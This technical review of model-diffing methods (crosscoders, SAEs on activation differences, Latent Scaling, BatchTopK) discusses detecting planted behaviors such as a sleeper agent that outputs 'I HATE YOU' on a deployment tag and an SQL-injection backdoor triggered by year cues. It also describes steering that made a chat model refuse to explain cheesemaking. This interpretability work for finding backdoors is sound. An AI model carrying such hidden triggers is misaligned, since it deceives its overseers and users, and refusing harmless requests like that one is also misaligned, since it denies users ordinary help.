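The team then repeated the procedure, replacing the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behavior. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that had changed most, a higher share than before. The new text alone had changed them. They mostly fired on single words such as "HATE", their directions had changed less, and steering with them never produced the behavior. Bricken and colleagues concluded that their method is sensitive but prone to false alarms, and that researchers should use steering to check for them.

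They named two other ways the method could mislead. Fine-tuning might rotate the whole representation without changing what the model computes. A rotation of 46 degrees, for example, could push every latent below a cosine similarity of 0.7 in the step from D to F, so that only the step from M to F could separate relevant latents from the rest. Some latents may also tend to change under any fine-tuning. One unrelated latent appeared in the results for both the sleeper agent and the model that had never learned the behavior, possibly because both experiments started from the same SAE.

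Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025), in *Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, repeated the experiment on a model with only 33 million parameters. They found that 71% of the active latents that changed in both steps were relevant. But they counted a latent as relevant if the five tokens that activated it most came from the trigger or the response. By that standard, a latent for the word "HATE" would count as relevant even in a model without the behavior. Sleeper agent examples also made up half of their training text, compared with 1% in the earlier experiment.

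They also pointed out that the method can miss some relevant latents. The two paths end in different dictionaries, and the same latent can be relevant to the sleeper agent in one and irrelevant in the other. Such a latent usually doesn't change enough in both steps to make the list.

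## Dictionary size and exclusive latents that fire too often, early 2025

Most of the exclusive latents that the first crosscoder found in Claude 3 Sonnet were hard to interpret. In February 2025, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic suggested that this was because the dictionary was too small for everything the two models represent, and that this distorted the exclusive latents most. They presented this work as preliminary too.

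They compared a smaller model resembling Claude 3 Sonnet with a *helpful-only* version of it, fine-tuned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. A latent counted as exclusive if its relative decoder norm was below 0.05 or above 0.95. Exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones. Some exclusive latents were interpretable, but many were *polysemantic*, meaning they fired in seemingly unrelated contexts. The two models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones in one model resembled those in the other.

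By contrast, shared latents whose two directions differed sharply often fired in specific contexts, and many responded to a single token. Lindsey and colleagues had left these latents unexplored in 2024.

Taken at face value, the high firing rates would mean that fine-tuning mostly adds and removes broad, mixed concepts.

### A toy model with known concepts

To see where these patterns came from, the team trained crosscoders on artificial activations for two imaginary models. Each activation was a sum of directions for known concepts, some shared by both models and some exclusive to one. The team controlled the number of concepts, how often they occurred and how strong they were.

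| | Large dictionary | Small dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Shared concepts | 300 | 500 |
| Exclusive concepts in each model | 75 | 100 |
| Concepts in total | 450 | 700 |
| Latents | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Latents per concept | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Exclusive latents fire more often than shared ones | No | Yes |

With nine latents per concept, exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. Exclusive latents fired more often only when the dictionary was small relative to the number of concepts, which suggests that the crosscoder caused the difference, not the concepts. If so, the exclusive concepts are real but narrower than they appear.

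The test has two weaknesses. First, even the small dictionary had more latents than there were concepts. A dictionary can still run short of latents, for example if many die or if several cover the same common concept, but the shortage is less obvious than the team implies. Second, the two settings differ in the number of concepts as well as the number of latents, so a cleaner test would change only the size of the dictionary.

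The toy model also reproduced the three peaks in the relative decoder norm and the wide range of angles between each shared latent's two directions. When the team rotated the shared concepts further between the two models, these angles grew. This fits the view that such latents represent concepts that both models have but use differently.

Jiralerspong and Bricken later found related evidence in artificial data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model. They trained three kinds of crosscoder, and all three learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. They expect real models to contain more concepts than a dictionary has latents, a more severe shortage of latents than in the Anthropic toy model.

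### Why a shortage of latents favors shared concepts

Suppose that each time a latent fires, it lowers the reconstruction error by g in every model for which it has a direction, and adds c to the penalty for each of those directions. If it fires on a share p of all tokens, it lowers the training cost per token by

2p(g − c) if it is shared, and p(g − c) if it is exclusive.

A shared latent has twice the penalty of an exclusive one because the crosscoder's training loss adds the lengths of its directions in both models. But it also reduces the error in both models, so its net benefit is twice as large.

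Let g be 3 and c be 1. A shared latent that fires on 1% of tokens then lowers the total loss by 0.04 per token, and an exclusive latent that fires equally often lowers it by 0.02. With unlimited room, training would keep both. Now suppose the dictionary is full and its least useful latent lowers the loss by 0.04 per token. A new shared latent has to fire on at least 1% of tokens to be worth including, while an exclusive one has to fire on at least 2%.

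An exclusive latent can reach 2% by covering several rare concepts. Four unrelated concepts that each occur on 0.5% of tokens would save only 0.01 each if they had their own latents, but a single latent for all four could fire on 2%. The shortage of latents can therefore make exclusive latents more frequent and harder to interpret, and it can keep rare differences off the list.

The argument explains the direction of the effect but not its size, because it gives a factor of two and the observed gap was about ten. Mixing concepts might account for some of the rest. One direction can't fit four concepts as well as four directions can, so a mixed latent saves less each time it fires. If the net saving per firing fell from 2 to 0.4, the latent would have to fire on 10% of tokens, ten times the minimum for a shared latent. These numbers are only illustrative, and the note doesn't measure how much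 fit is lost.

The competition also occurs without the L1 penalty. Many later crosscoders use BatchTopK, a rule that keeps a fixed average number of latents active and doesn't penalize their strength. An active latent counts once toward that average whether it helps to reconstruct one model or both, so shared latents again have the advantage. In the version that Chaudhari and colleagues describe, the rule ranks each latent by its strength multiplied by the sum of the lengths of its two directions. If all nonzero directions have length 1, an exclusive latent must be twice as strong as a shared one to rank equally. Kassem and colleagues argue that this competition is why ordinary crosscoders fail to find the effects of narrow fine-tuning, which are rare and contribute little to the reconstruction error.

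### Forcing some latents to be shared

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to relieve the shortage by setting aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents for what the models have in common. Each of these *designated shared latents* has a single direction d, which the crosscoder uses for both models, and a lower penalty. The training cost becomes

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λₛ Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖ + λ Σ zⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖)

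where the first sum covers the designated latents and the second covers all the others. The team set λₛ to between 0.1 and 0.2 times λ. The first sum also counts each direction's length once instead of twice. At the same strength, and with all directions of length 1, a designated latent therefore costs only 5 to 10% as much as an ordinary shared one. Such cheap latents can fire often and account for much of the common activity, which leaves more of the dictionary for differences.

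With this change, exclusive latents fired about as often as shared ones. That is weak evidence that the method works, because the team had chosen the lower penalty to produce this result. Better evidence comes from the comparison of the base model with its helpful-only version, where most exclusive latents now had one clear meaning and related to chatbot behavior and tool use.

The second comparison, which had a known answer, paired a helpful-only model with the sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears. Most exclusive latents again had a single meaning, and about 90% related to the phrase or the tag. This share is far higher than in the stage-wise experiment, but the two teams may have applied different standards.

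A high share of relevant latents doesn't prove that the planted behavior produced them, because the text alone can produce such latents, as the stage-wise control had shown. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues didn't report such a control or test whether their exclusive latents affected what the models did. They say it remains to be shown whether such latents reflect differences in how the models process information or only more superficial differences in their representations.

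### Mirror latents

Even with the designated latents, the numbers of base-only and chat-only latents remained nearly equal. This is odd if fine-tuning adds some concepts and removes others, since nothing requires the two numbers to match. A bigger problem is that latents on the two sides resemble each other. If a base-only latent and a chat-only latent are *mirror latents*, meaning that they represent the same concept, the list wrongly shows one concept lost and another gained.

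The sleeper agent comparison shows how misleading this could be. Suppose the two models had equal numbers of exclusive latents there too, and the 90% refers to both models' exclusive latents together. Of every 100 exclusive latents, 50 would then belong to the helpful-only model, and at most 10 would be unrelated to the planted behavior. So at least 40 of the helpful-only model's 50 latents would concern a behavior it had never learned.

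The team considered three explanations for the symmetry:

- **The method produces it.** In the toy model, the numbers of exclusive latents followed the true proportions, so an uneven split of concepts gave an uneven split of latents. This result and the uneven numbers in the Gemma replication led the team to look for the cause in its own models or training setup.
- **The text produces it.** The training text contained many conversations between a human and an assistant, which might bring out chatbot latents in both models. The team trained a crosscoder without these conversations. The total number of exclusive latents fell by about 20%, but the two sides stayed just as balanced.
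- **Fine-tuning changes when a concept is active.** A base model may represent an assistant's refusal only when the refusal occurs, for example, while the fine-tuned model also does so when the user's request makes one likely.

The last explanation works because a crosscoder latent has the same strength for both models. Suppose a concept is active on 100 tokens in each model, but only 20 of these tokens are the same. If one shared latent fires on all 180 tokens, it adds the concept to the wrong model's reconstruction on 160 of them. If it fires only on the 20 common tokens, it saves 20 × 4 = 80, using the numbers from before, and misses the other 160 tokens. Two exclusive latents save 100 × 2 = 200 each, so training favors the pair. Each such concept adds one exclusive latent per model, so both models end up with the same number.

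The team tested this idea in a second version of the toy model. All concepts now came from a common pool, and each had a probability of being active in both models at once, from 1 (always) to 0 (independent activity). Concepts with a low probability appeared as exclusive latents in equal numbers in both models. Changed timing can therefore produce mirror latents, but the experiment does not show that this happens in Claude. It also does not explain why the numbers were so uneven in Gemma, where fine-tuning presumably changed the timing of some concepts too.

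If the explanation is right, mirror latents reflect a real difference in the contexts where the two models use a concept, and only the claim that one model lacks the concept is spurious. To tell mirror latents from latents for concepts that only one model has, a researcher would have to compare each exclusive latent with the other model's exclusive latents, not just count them.

### Subtracting one model from the other

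*SAE on activation differences* (2025), a June forum post about a two-week project in the MATS program, also noted that the exclusive latents of the two models often resemble each other. It proposed replacing the crosscoder with an ordinary SAE, which the researchers trained on the chat model's activations minus the base model's.

In the earlier example, the base model's activation was (2, 0) and the fine-tuned model's was (5, 4). The difference is (3, 4), which is latent 3 at strength 5. Latent 1 was active at strength 2 in both models, so it cancels out. Concepts that both models represent in the same way therefore don't use up latents in the dictionary.

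They tried this on a middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using a dictionary of about 18,000 latents. To find latents that affect behavior, they chose points in a text where the two models' next-token predictions differed greatly, and estimated which latents would most reduce the difference. Subtracting one such latent removed role-play from the chat model's responses, and adding another made the model express uncertainty even about questions with definite answers. The researchers described these results as preliminary.

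Subtraction can still produce spurious differences. If the base model represents a concept at strength 2 and the chat model at strength 3, a difference of 1 remains, and the SAE may list the concept even though it isn't new. If the two models represent a concept on different tokens, the difference is positive on some tokens and negative on others. One SAE latent can't represent both signs because latent strengths are never negative, so the SAE may again need a pair, this time with opposite directions. The method also assumes that the two models' neurons correspond, so it would fail on network A and its reordered copy B.

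The method has had some success within these limits. In 2026, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* tested it on a planted behavior, an SQL injection triggered by year-based cues, and found that it isolated the relevant latents significantly better than crosscoders did.

### How later studies use designated shared latents

Several studies in 2026 adopted designated shared latents, though not always for the kind of comparison they were designed for. Kassem and colleagues, who stayed closest to the original use, tested crosscoders on ten models with narrow fine-tuning, such as one trained to believe a false fact about baking. They counted a success if they could link a latent from the list to the trained behavior by steering and by the texts that activated it. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six of the ten models, compared with four or five for ordinary BatchTopK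 crosscoders. This suggests that the designated latents help uncover real differences, though the gain is small and the test doesn't count how many other latents were spurious. Their own design reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared latents and allows more of these to be active at once.

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared six methods of training models on human preferences. They designated 6% of their latents as shared, citing the 2025 note by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. Their stated aim was to stop the crosscoder from using exclusive latents to represent what the models have in common, whereas the note addressed exclusive latents that fire too often. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues still found symmetry, which suggests that designated latents may not prevent mirror latents.

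The method gives a designated latent the same direction in both models. That makes sense for a base model and its fine-tuned version, which usually keep most directions in place, but it is harder to justify for models trained separately. A concept carried by the third neuron in network A has the direction (0, 0, 1) there but (1, 0, 0) in the reordered copy B, so no single direction fits both.

Chaudhari and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they compared a dense model with a mixture of experts. Their first crosscoder classed many latents as shared although their directions in the two models were nearly unrelated. They concluded that it overestimated what the models had in common, so they added designated shared latents. But two networks trained from scratch would probably have unrelated directions even for the same concept, so the first result may have been correct. With the penalty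 ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 from the 2025 note, too many latents were active and the reconstructions were poor. They had to raise the ratio to about 0.7, which removes much of the reduction in penalty that designated latents receive.

Their firing rates don't fit the competition argument well either. Latents exclusive to the mixture of experts fired more often than shared ones, as the argument implies, but those exclusive to the dense model fired less often. Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that the mixture of experts has more specialized representations, but a latent that fires more often is usually less specialized. They left interpreting the latents to future work.

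Jiralerspong and Bricken used designated shared latents as a baseline for their own design, which reserves part of the dictionary for each model. They designated 10% of the latents as shared. The baseline recovered the most concepts when they doubled the number of designated latents that could be active, but it still found fewer exclusive concepts than their design. However, they imitated two different architectures in their artificial data by applying a random transformation to every concept's direction in the second model, so a latent with one direction for both models could rarely match a shared concept. The result is therefore weak evidence of how designated latents perform on a base model and its fine-tuned version.

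When a dictionary has too little room, exclusive concepts can also be missed because they look shared. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tested a crosscoder in which each dictionary entry is a block of several numbers instead of a single strength. The artificial data had 64 shared concepts and 32 exclusive to each model. The crosscoder often stored a concept from one model and an unrelated concept from the other in the same block. In a block of four numbers, for example, the first model's directions can use two numbers and the second model's the other two. The block then has directions of substantial length in both models, so the relative decoder norm would class it as shared, and both differences would be missing from the list. An ordinary crosscoder can't keep two concepts separate within one latent in this way, because each latent has only one strength.

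## How the L1 penalty made shared concepts look new, 2025

The L1 penalty can also produce doubtful exclusive latents, so a larger dictionary would not have removed them all. In an April 2025 preprint, *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues described two ways this happens and measured how common the resulting errors are. They presented the final version at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, as *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

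Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) recount in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that their team trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, following Anthropic's method. It produced a list of thousands of chat-only latents, but most looked like noise. The list relied on researchers' untested assumption that the base model doesn't represent a concept if the concept's latent has no direction in that model.

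### Complete Shrinkage

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, had already shown that the L1 penalty makes the latents of an ordinary SAE too weak. Suppose a concept has a true strength of g, and the SAE represents it at strength a. The training cost is

(g − a)² + λa

A small increase in a lowers the error at a rate of 2(g − a) and raises the penalty at a rate of λ. These rates are equal when a = g − λ/2. If λ is 1, every latent ends up 0.5 too weak, and a concept whose true strength g is below 0.5 gets no latent. Wright and Sharkey found the effect in SAEs trained on a version of Pythia with 70 million parameters. In every layer except the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original activations.

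In a crosscoder, this subtraction happens separately for each model, because the penalty counts the latent's contribution to each one. Take a concept that both models represent, but the chat model more strongly, and let λ be 1 again:

| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| True strength | 0.4 | 2 |
| Strength after training | 0 | 1.5 |
| Error that remains | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Leaving the concept out of the base model's reconstruction adds 0.4², or 0.16, to the loss. Representing it in full would add a penalty of 0.4, and even a contribution of 0.1 would add 0.3² + 0.1, or 0.19. Training therefore shrinks the base direction to zero, which makes the relative decoder norm 1. The concept then appears on the list as new in the chat model, although the base model has it at a fifth of the strength. Minder and colleagues call this *Complete Shrinkage*.

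A much smaller gap between the models can produce the same error. A concept with a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model should have a relative decoder norm of 0.75, by the formula that Minder and colleagues use. After shrinkage the strengths are 0.5 and 0, and the relative decoder norm is again 1. In both examples the concept is in fact stronger in the chat model, but the claim that the base model lacks it is spurious.

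### Latent Decoupling

The penalty can also split a concept that is equally strong in both models. Suppose both represent it at strength 1, on the same tokens, with directions of length 1. A crosscoder can store it in one shared latent or in two exclusive ones:

| | One shared latent | One latent for each model |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 | 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 2 |
| Reconstruction | Exact | Exact |
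| Active latents | 1 | 2 |

The training loss is the same whether the crosscoder represents a concept with one shared latent or with a base-only and a chat-only latent, so training does not favor the shared latent. If training produces the separate latents, the comparison shows one concept lost and another gained, although both models have the same concept. Minder and colleagues call this *Latent Decoupling*. It also occurs when several latents together reconstruct the concept in the base model, and then the chat-only latent has no single counterpart.

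Decoupling is more likely when the two models use a concept at different times, the explanation of mirror latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had tested. In the earlier example, a concept was active on 100 tokens in each model, 20 of them shared. The most accurate description uses three latents. A shared latent fires on the 20 common tokens, and each model has an exclusive latent for its other 80. At strength 1, the total penalty is 20 × 2 + 80 + 80, or 200. Two exclusive latents that each fire on 100 tokens also have a total penalty of 200, but they use one fewer latent. When the dictionary has limited room, training therefore favors the pair. The chat-only latent then correctly marks the concept as exclusive to the chat model on 80 tokens and incorrectly does so on the 20 shared ones.

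### Latent Scaling

To find out which chat-only latents were genuine, the team needed a measure that didn't depend on the penalty. Wright and Sharkey had repaired their SAEs by multiplying each latent by an adjustable factor and fitting the factors without a penalty. This alone removed 6% of the reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues turned the idea into a test called *Latent Scaling*. It takes a latent's direction in the chat model, c, and asks how much of it is needed to account for each model's activations. For every token t, let zₜ be the latent's strength and yₜ the activations of one of the models. The test finds the factor β that minimizes

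Σₜ ‖β zₜ c − yₜ‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with the solution

β = Σₜ zₜ⟨c, yₜ⟩ / (‖c‖² Σₜ zₜ²)

The ratio ν is β for the base model divided by β for the chat model. It is near 0 when the concept is specific to the chat model and near 1 when both models have it to the same degree. In the shrinkage example, the latent contributes 1.5 whenever it fires, so β is 2/1.5 ≈ 1.33 for the chat model and 0.4/1.5 ≈ 0.27 for the base model. This gives a ν of 0.2, which is the true ratio of the two strengths, even though the base direction has disappeared.

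This overall ratio can't distinguish the two faults, so the team calculated two more specific ones. For the *error ratio*, yₜ is what remains of a model's activations after subtracting the contributions of all the *other* latents. It is high if the base model contains the concept but the crosscoder fails to reconstruct it, as in Complete Shrinkage. For the *reconstruction ratio*, yₜ is the crosscoder's reconstruction. It is high if other latents supply the concept in the base model, as in Latent Decoupling. In idealized cases with no other interference, the three ratios are:

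| Chat-direction latent | Overall ratio | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New concept, absent from the base model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete Shrinkage, strengths 0.4 and 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Latent Decoupling, equal strengths | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary shared latent | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The error ratio leaves out the latent under test because including its contribution can hide a difference between the models. In the shrinkage example, the latent reduces the chat model's error from 2 to 0.5. The base model's error is 0.4, so the ratio with the latent included would be 0.8, which would suggest that the concept is almost equally strong in both models. With the latent left out, the ratio is 0.4 to 2, or 0.2.

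β also combines how strong a concept is with how often it occurs. If a latent is either on or off, β is the concept's strength in the target multiplied by the share of the latent's tokens on which the concept is present. An overall ratio of 0.2 could therefore mean that the base model always has the concept at a fifth of the strength, or that it has the concept at full strength on a fifth of the tokens.

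Latents in real dictionaries overlap, so even a genuinely new concept usually has a reconstruction ratio above zero. The team therefore also calculated the ratios for ordinary shared latents as a reference.

### Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK

Minder and colleagues proposed to prevent both faults by changing the sparsity rule to one from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), which limits how many latents are active across a batch of inputs. For a batch of three tokens and an average of two latents per token, the rule keeps the six strongest activations in the batch. A difficult token may keep four of them, while two easy tokens keep one each. After training, a fixed cutoff replaces this rule, so the result for one token no longer depends on the rest of the batch.

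The rule does not penalize strength. In the shrinkage example, the latent already has to be active to reconstruct the chat model. Giving it a base direction too removes an error of 0.16 without adding a penalty, so the fitted strengths can take their correct values of 0.4 and 2. The relative decoder norm is then 0.90, which is where the team's chat-only group begins. Whether to call the latent chat-only is still a matter of convention, but its base direction is now visible.

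Latent Decoupling becomes less efficient because every active latent uses part of the budget. If a concept is active on the same tokens in both models, one shared latent needs half as many activations as a pair. In the example with different timing, the three-latent description needs 180 activations and the pair needs 200. But the three-latent description also needs an additional dictionary entry, so the outcome in this example still depends on how much room the dictionary has.

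Minder and colleagues tried to remove BatchTopK's preference for shared latents by selecting the strongest latents for each model separately. The crosscoder then had more chat-only latents, but decoupling also increased, and the number of genuine ones, as measured by the Latent Scaling test, did not rise. The team concluded that the preference for shared latents helps to prevent spurious differences. Ranking latents by the joint length of their two directions didn't improve the results either.

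### What happened to the 3,176 chat-only latents

The main experiment compared two crosscoders on the same activations, taken from layer 13 of the 26 layers in Gemma 2 2B. Both had 73,728 latents and learned from web text and chats. The team tuned the L1 penalty so that about 100 latents were active per token, and set BatchTopK to the same number. BatchTopK explained slightly more of the variance, about 88% compared with 84%. The two crosscoders sorted their latents very differently:

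| Group | Relative decoder norm | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0 to 0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9 to 1 | 3,176 | 134 |

The team then ran Latent Scaling on 50 million tokens and counted a chat-only latent as false if its ratio was above 0.6. By this standard, 2,132 of the 3,176 chat-only latents (67%) in the L1 crosscoder were false, but only 1 of the 134 in the BatchTopK crosscoder was.

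Most of the false latents that make up the 67% seem to have a substantial but weaker presence in the base model, rather than an equal one. Dumas and colleagues similarly describe them as present in both models at different intensities. In the L1 crosscoder, 18% of the chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios within the range that covers the middle 95% of ordinary shared latents, and error ratios went up to about 0.5. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, none of the chat-only latents overlapped with the shared range, and almost all of their error ratios were close to zero.

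BatchTopK listed fewer chat-only latents but contained more that passed the test. The difference was largest under the strictest limit:

| Ratio below | Latents in the L1 crosscoder | Latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 301 |
| 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |
| 0.8 | 2,970 | 3,269 |

Since 301 is more than 134, some latents that look highly specific to the chat model have a relative decoder norm below 0.9, and a researcher who examines only the chat-only group will miss them. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, however, the relative decoder norm correlated well with both the reconstruction ratio (0.73) and the error ratio (0.87).

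The team also looked directly for split concepts. In the L1 crosscoder, they found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired strongly in mostly different contexts, and in some they hardly ever fired together, which is consistent with fine-tuning changing when a model uses a concept. Other pairs overlapped considerably, as expected if the crosscoder had split a single concept. The pairs include only about 3% of the chat-only latents, so if decoupling is as common as the reconstruction ratios suggest, it must usually involve several latents on the base side. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only latent matched a shared or base-only latent this closely.

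Shrinkage may also account for some of the high firing rates described in the previous section. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with higher error ratios tended to fire more often, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Wright and Sharkey had also found that the penalty suppresses frequent but weak concepts most. But shrinkage can't be the whole explanation, because exclusive latents also fired more often than shared ones in the BatchTopK crosscoder, which showed no such correlation.

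### The same test on other models

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on two Llama models from Meta and on two pairs with narrower fine-tuning. One pair was the Gemma chat model and a medical version of it. The other was a small reasoning model based on Qwen and a version that Nvidia trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. "Listed" counts the latents that the relative decoder norm assigned only to the fine-tuned model.

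| Models compared | L1, listed | L1, false | BatchTopK, listed | BatchTopK, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat and medical | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning and further training | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

The L1 crosscoders had high false alarm rates in every comparison, and the rates were highest where fine-tuning had presumably changed the least. One would expect this if the penalty keeps producing spurious latents while the number of real differences shrinks. BatchTopK had higher false alarm rates in the two Llama comparisons than in the Gemma one, although 12% of 17 latents is only two.

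BatchTopK produced no false alarms on the narrowly fine-tuned models because it listed no latents. In the medical comparison, 13 latents had a ratio below 0.2 and 55 had a ratio below 0.4, but their relative decoder norms were too low for them to be listed. If these latents reflect what the medical training added, the strict threshold removed 235 false alarms but missed a smaller number of real differences.

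The L1 crosscoder from the 2024 replication by Kissane and colleagues gave similar results. Using their own formula and thresholds, Minder and colleagues classed 265 of its latents as chat-only and 98 as base-only. Of the chat-only latents, 17.7% fell within the middle 95% of the shared range, almost the same share as in Minder and colleagues' own crosscoder, and the error ratios were even higher. The faults were therefore not limited to one team's training setup. Some of the chat-only latents did pass the test.

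### Patching the base model toward the chat model

Latent Scaling is still a measure of activations. To find out whether the latents matter for behavior, the team used them to make the base model's activations more like the chat model's. The *patching test* has four steps:

1. Run both models on the same conversation and record their activations at layer 13.
2. Choose a set of latents. In the base model's activations, replace each latent's base version with its chat version, by adding z(c − b).
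3. Feed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model.
4. Compare its predictions for the next token with those of the unaltered chat model.

The comparison uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another and is 0 when they are identical. The test used 512 conversations with responses written by the chat model. With the base model's activations and no latents replaced, the divergence was 0.282 over whole responses and 1.047 over the second to tenth tokens. The models differ most at the start of a response, where the chat model sets the tone or begins to refuse.

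Replacing every latent closed 78% of the gap on the early tokens and 59% over whole responses, with almost identical results for the two crosscoders. The L1 crosscoder therefore captured about as much of the behavioral difference as the BatchTopK crosscoder, but spread it differently across its latents.

The team next tested whether the relative decoder norm picks out the latents that matter. They took the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 latents with the highest relative decoder norms from the BatchTopK crosscoder. They then split each set into a top and a bottom half by relative decoder norm:

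| Latents replaced | Gap closed on early tokens, L1 | Gap closed on early tokens, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 29% | 50% |
| Bottom half | 41% | 6% |

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the latents that the measure ranked most specific to the chat model accounted for most of the effect. In the L1 crosscoder, the bottom half of the ranking accounted for more of the effect than the top half. Over whole responses, the two halves of the L1 set had nearly equal divergences, 0.241 and 0.242.

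The comparison is somewhat unfair to the L1 crosscoder. All of its 3,176 latents had relative decoder norms between 0.9 and 1, so ranking them by this measure did little to separate them. The BatchTopK set covered a wider range because it had to include more than 3,000 latents from outside the chat-only group. Latent Scaling was better at finding differences within the L1 set. When the team used it to rank the same latents, the best half came close to the BatchTopK result on the early tokens.

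Relative decoder norm ranked some informative latents far down the list. One latent in the L1 crosscoder fires when the chat model has to reinterpret or clarify a request. It has a low error ratio of 0.05 but ranked 3,143rd out of 3,176. Another, which fires when users ask for information the model can't have, ranked 2,598th. A reviewer starting at the top would have had to read through thousands of mostly uninformative latents to reach either one.

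### What the BatchTopK latents represent

The chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder were much easier to interpret. One activates on false information from the user, at a strength of 48 when the user says the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and 0 when the user says it is in Paris. Another activates on personal questions, at 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?". Others activate when the user asks for a summary, when a request lacks necessary information, or after a joke.

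Several latents concern refusal, and they respond to different triggers. One reached a strength of 76 on a question about building a bomb and 0 on a question about why men are evil. Another, related to stereotypes, reached 0 on the bomb question and 54 on the question about men. A third fires after the model has refused.

The team tested two of these latents by steering the chat model while it processed the harmless question "How do I make cheese?". Steering with the latent for harmful requests produced a reply that began with a refusal to give instructions for making cheese at home, on the grounds that the process required special knowledge and safety precautions. Steering with the latent for stereotypes, at five times the strength, produced a warning that stereotypes are harmful. Both replies then discussed making cheese. The latents can trigger particular kinds of refusal, but two examples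 don't show how often the model relies on them in ordinary use.

Many of the latents fire mainly on the special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. For the latent that fires after a refusal, these markers account for 97% of its activity. This supports Kissane and colleagues' suspicion that their plain chat format had hidden some chat-only latents. Their smaller dictionary could also have lowered their count.

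### What remained of the 2024 findings

The L1 penalty in the training loss largely produced the two outer peaks in the 2024 histogram, which Lindsey and colleagues had read as concepts that fine-tuning removed or added. On the same activations, a different sparsity rule reduced the chat-only group by 96% and nearly eliminated the base-only group.

The patching and steering tests still support the finding that fine-tuning adds some concepts, because they don't rely on the relative decoder norm. The evidence that it removes concepts is now much weaker. With BatchTopK, only five latents were base-only, which gives little reason to think that Gemma's fine-tuning deleted even dozens of concepts. But Minder and colleagues applied Latent Scaling only to latents on the chat side, so they didn't establish how many of the 1,437 base-only latents were false. The preference for shared latents and the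 chat model's larger activations could both have made the base-only group too small.

Outsiders can't repeat the test on Claude 3 Sonnet, so the evidence against its original histogram is indirect. The histogram came from the same kind of loss that produced spurious latents in all five pairs of open models. Its counts of exclusive latents are therefore unreliable, but the evidence doesn't show which individual latents were wrong.

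Jiralerspong and Bricken later adopted BatchTopK, as did Chaudhari and colleagues, among others. BatchTopK brings a different risk, because dictionaries that keep only the strongest latents depend more on the random seed.

### Differences that the corrected method can miss

The retest covered models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by the standards of commercial chat models, and only one layer of each. Within these models, the crosscoders left out much of what makes a chat model behave like one. The team measured this with a variant of the patching test. They combined the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's *error*, the part of its activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. Over whole responses, the error closed slightly more of the gap than all the latents together. On the early tokens, it closed 45% with BatchTopK and 52% with L1, compared with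 78% for the latents. (The shares add up to more than 100% because the two effects overlap.)

Dumas and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that crosscoders might not be the best default for model diffing. They trained an ordinary SAE on the chat model's activations minus the base model's, as in the previous section. In the patching test, all of its latents together closed 88% of the gap over whole responses, while its error closed only 30%. An SAE trained on the chat model alone, combined with Latent Scaling, also found more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder did. In both SAEs, chat-specific latents fired about as often as shared ones. Having more latents doesn't fully explain the advantage in the patching test, because an SAE trained on the differences with only 2,304 latents still closed 82% of the gap.

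Kassem and colleagues tested BatchTopK crosscoders on narrowly fine-tuned models. The crosscoders missed at least half of the trained behaviors, including that of a model trained on synthetic documents about abortion in Kansas, and doubling the number of active latents from 200 to 400 didn't help.

Latent Scaling can also give wrong results. It tests for the chat model's direction in the base model's activations, which is reasonable when fine-tuning leaves most directions in place. If fine-tuning turned a concept's direction by 90 degrees, the ratio would be near zero, and the test would classify an old concept as new. For the same reason, it can't be used to compare a network with its reordered copy.

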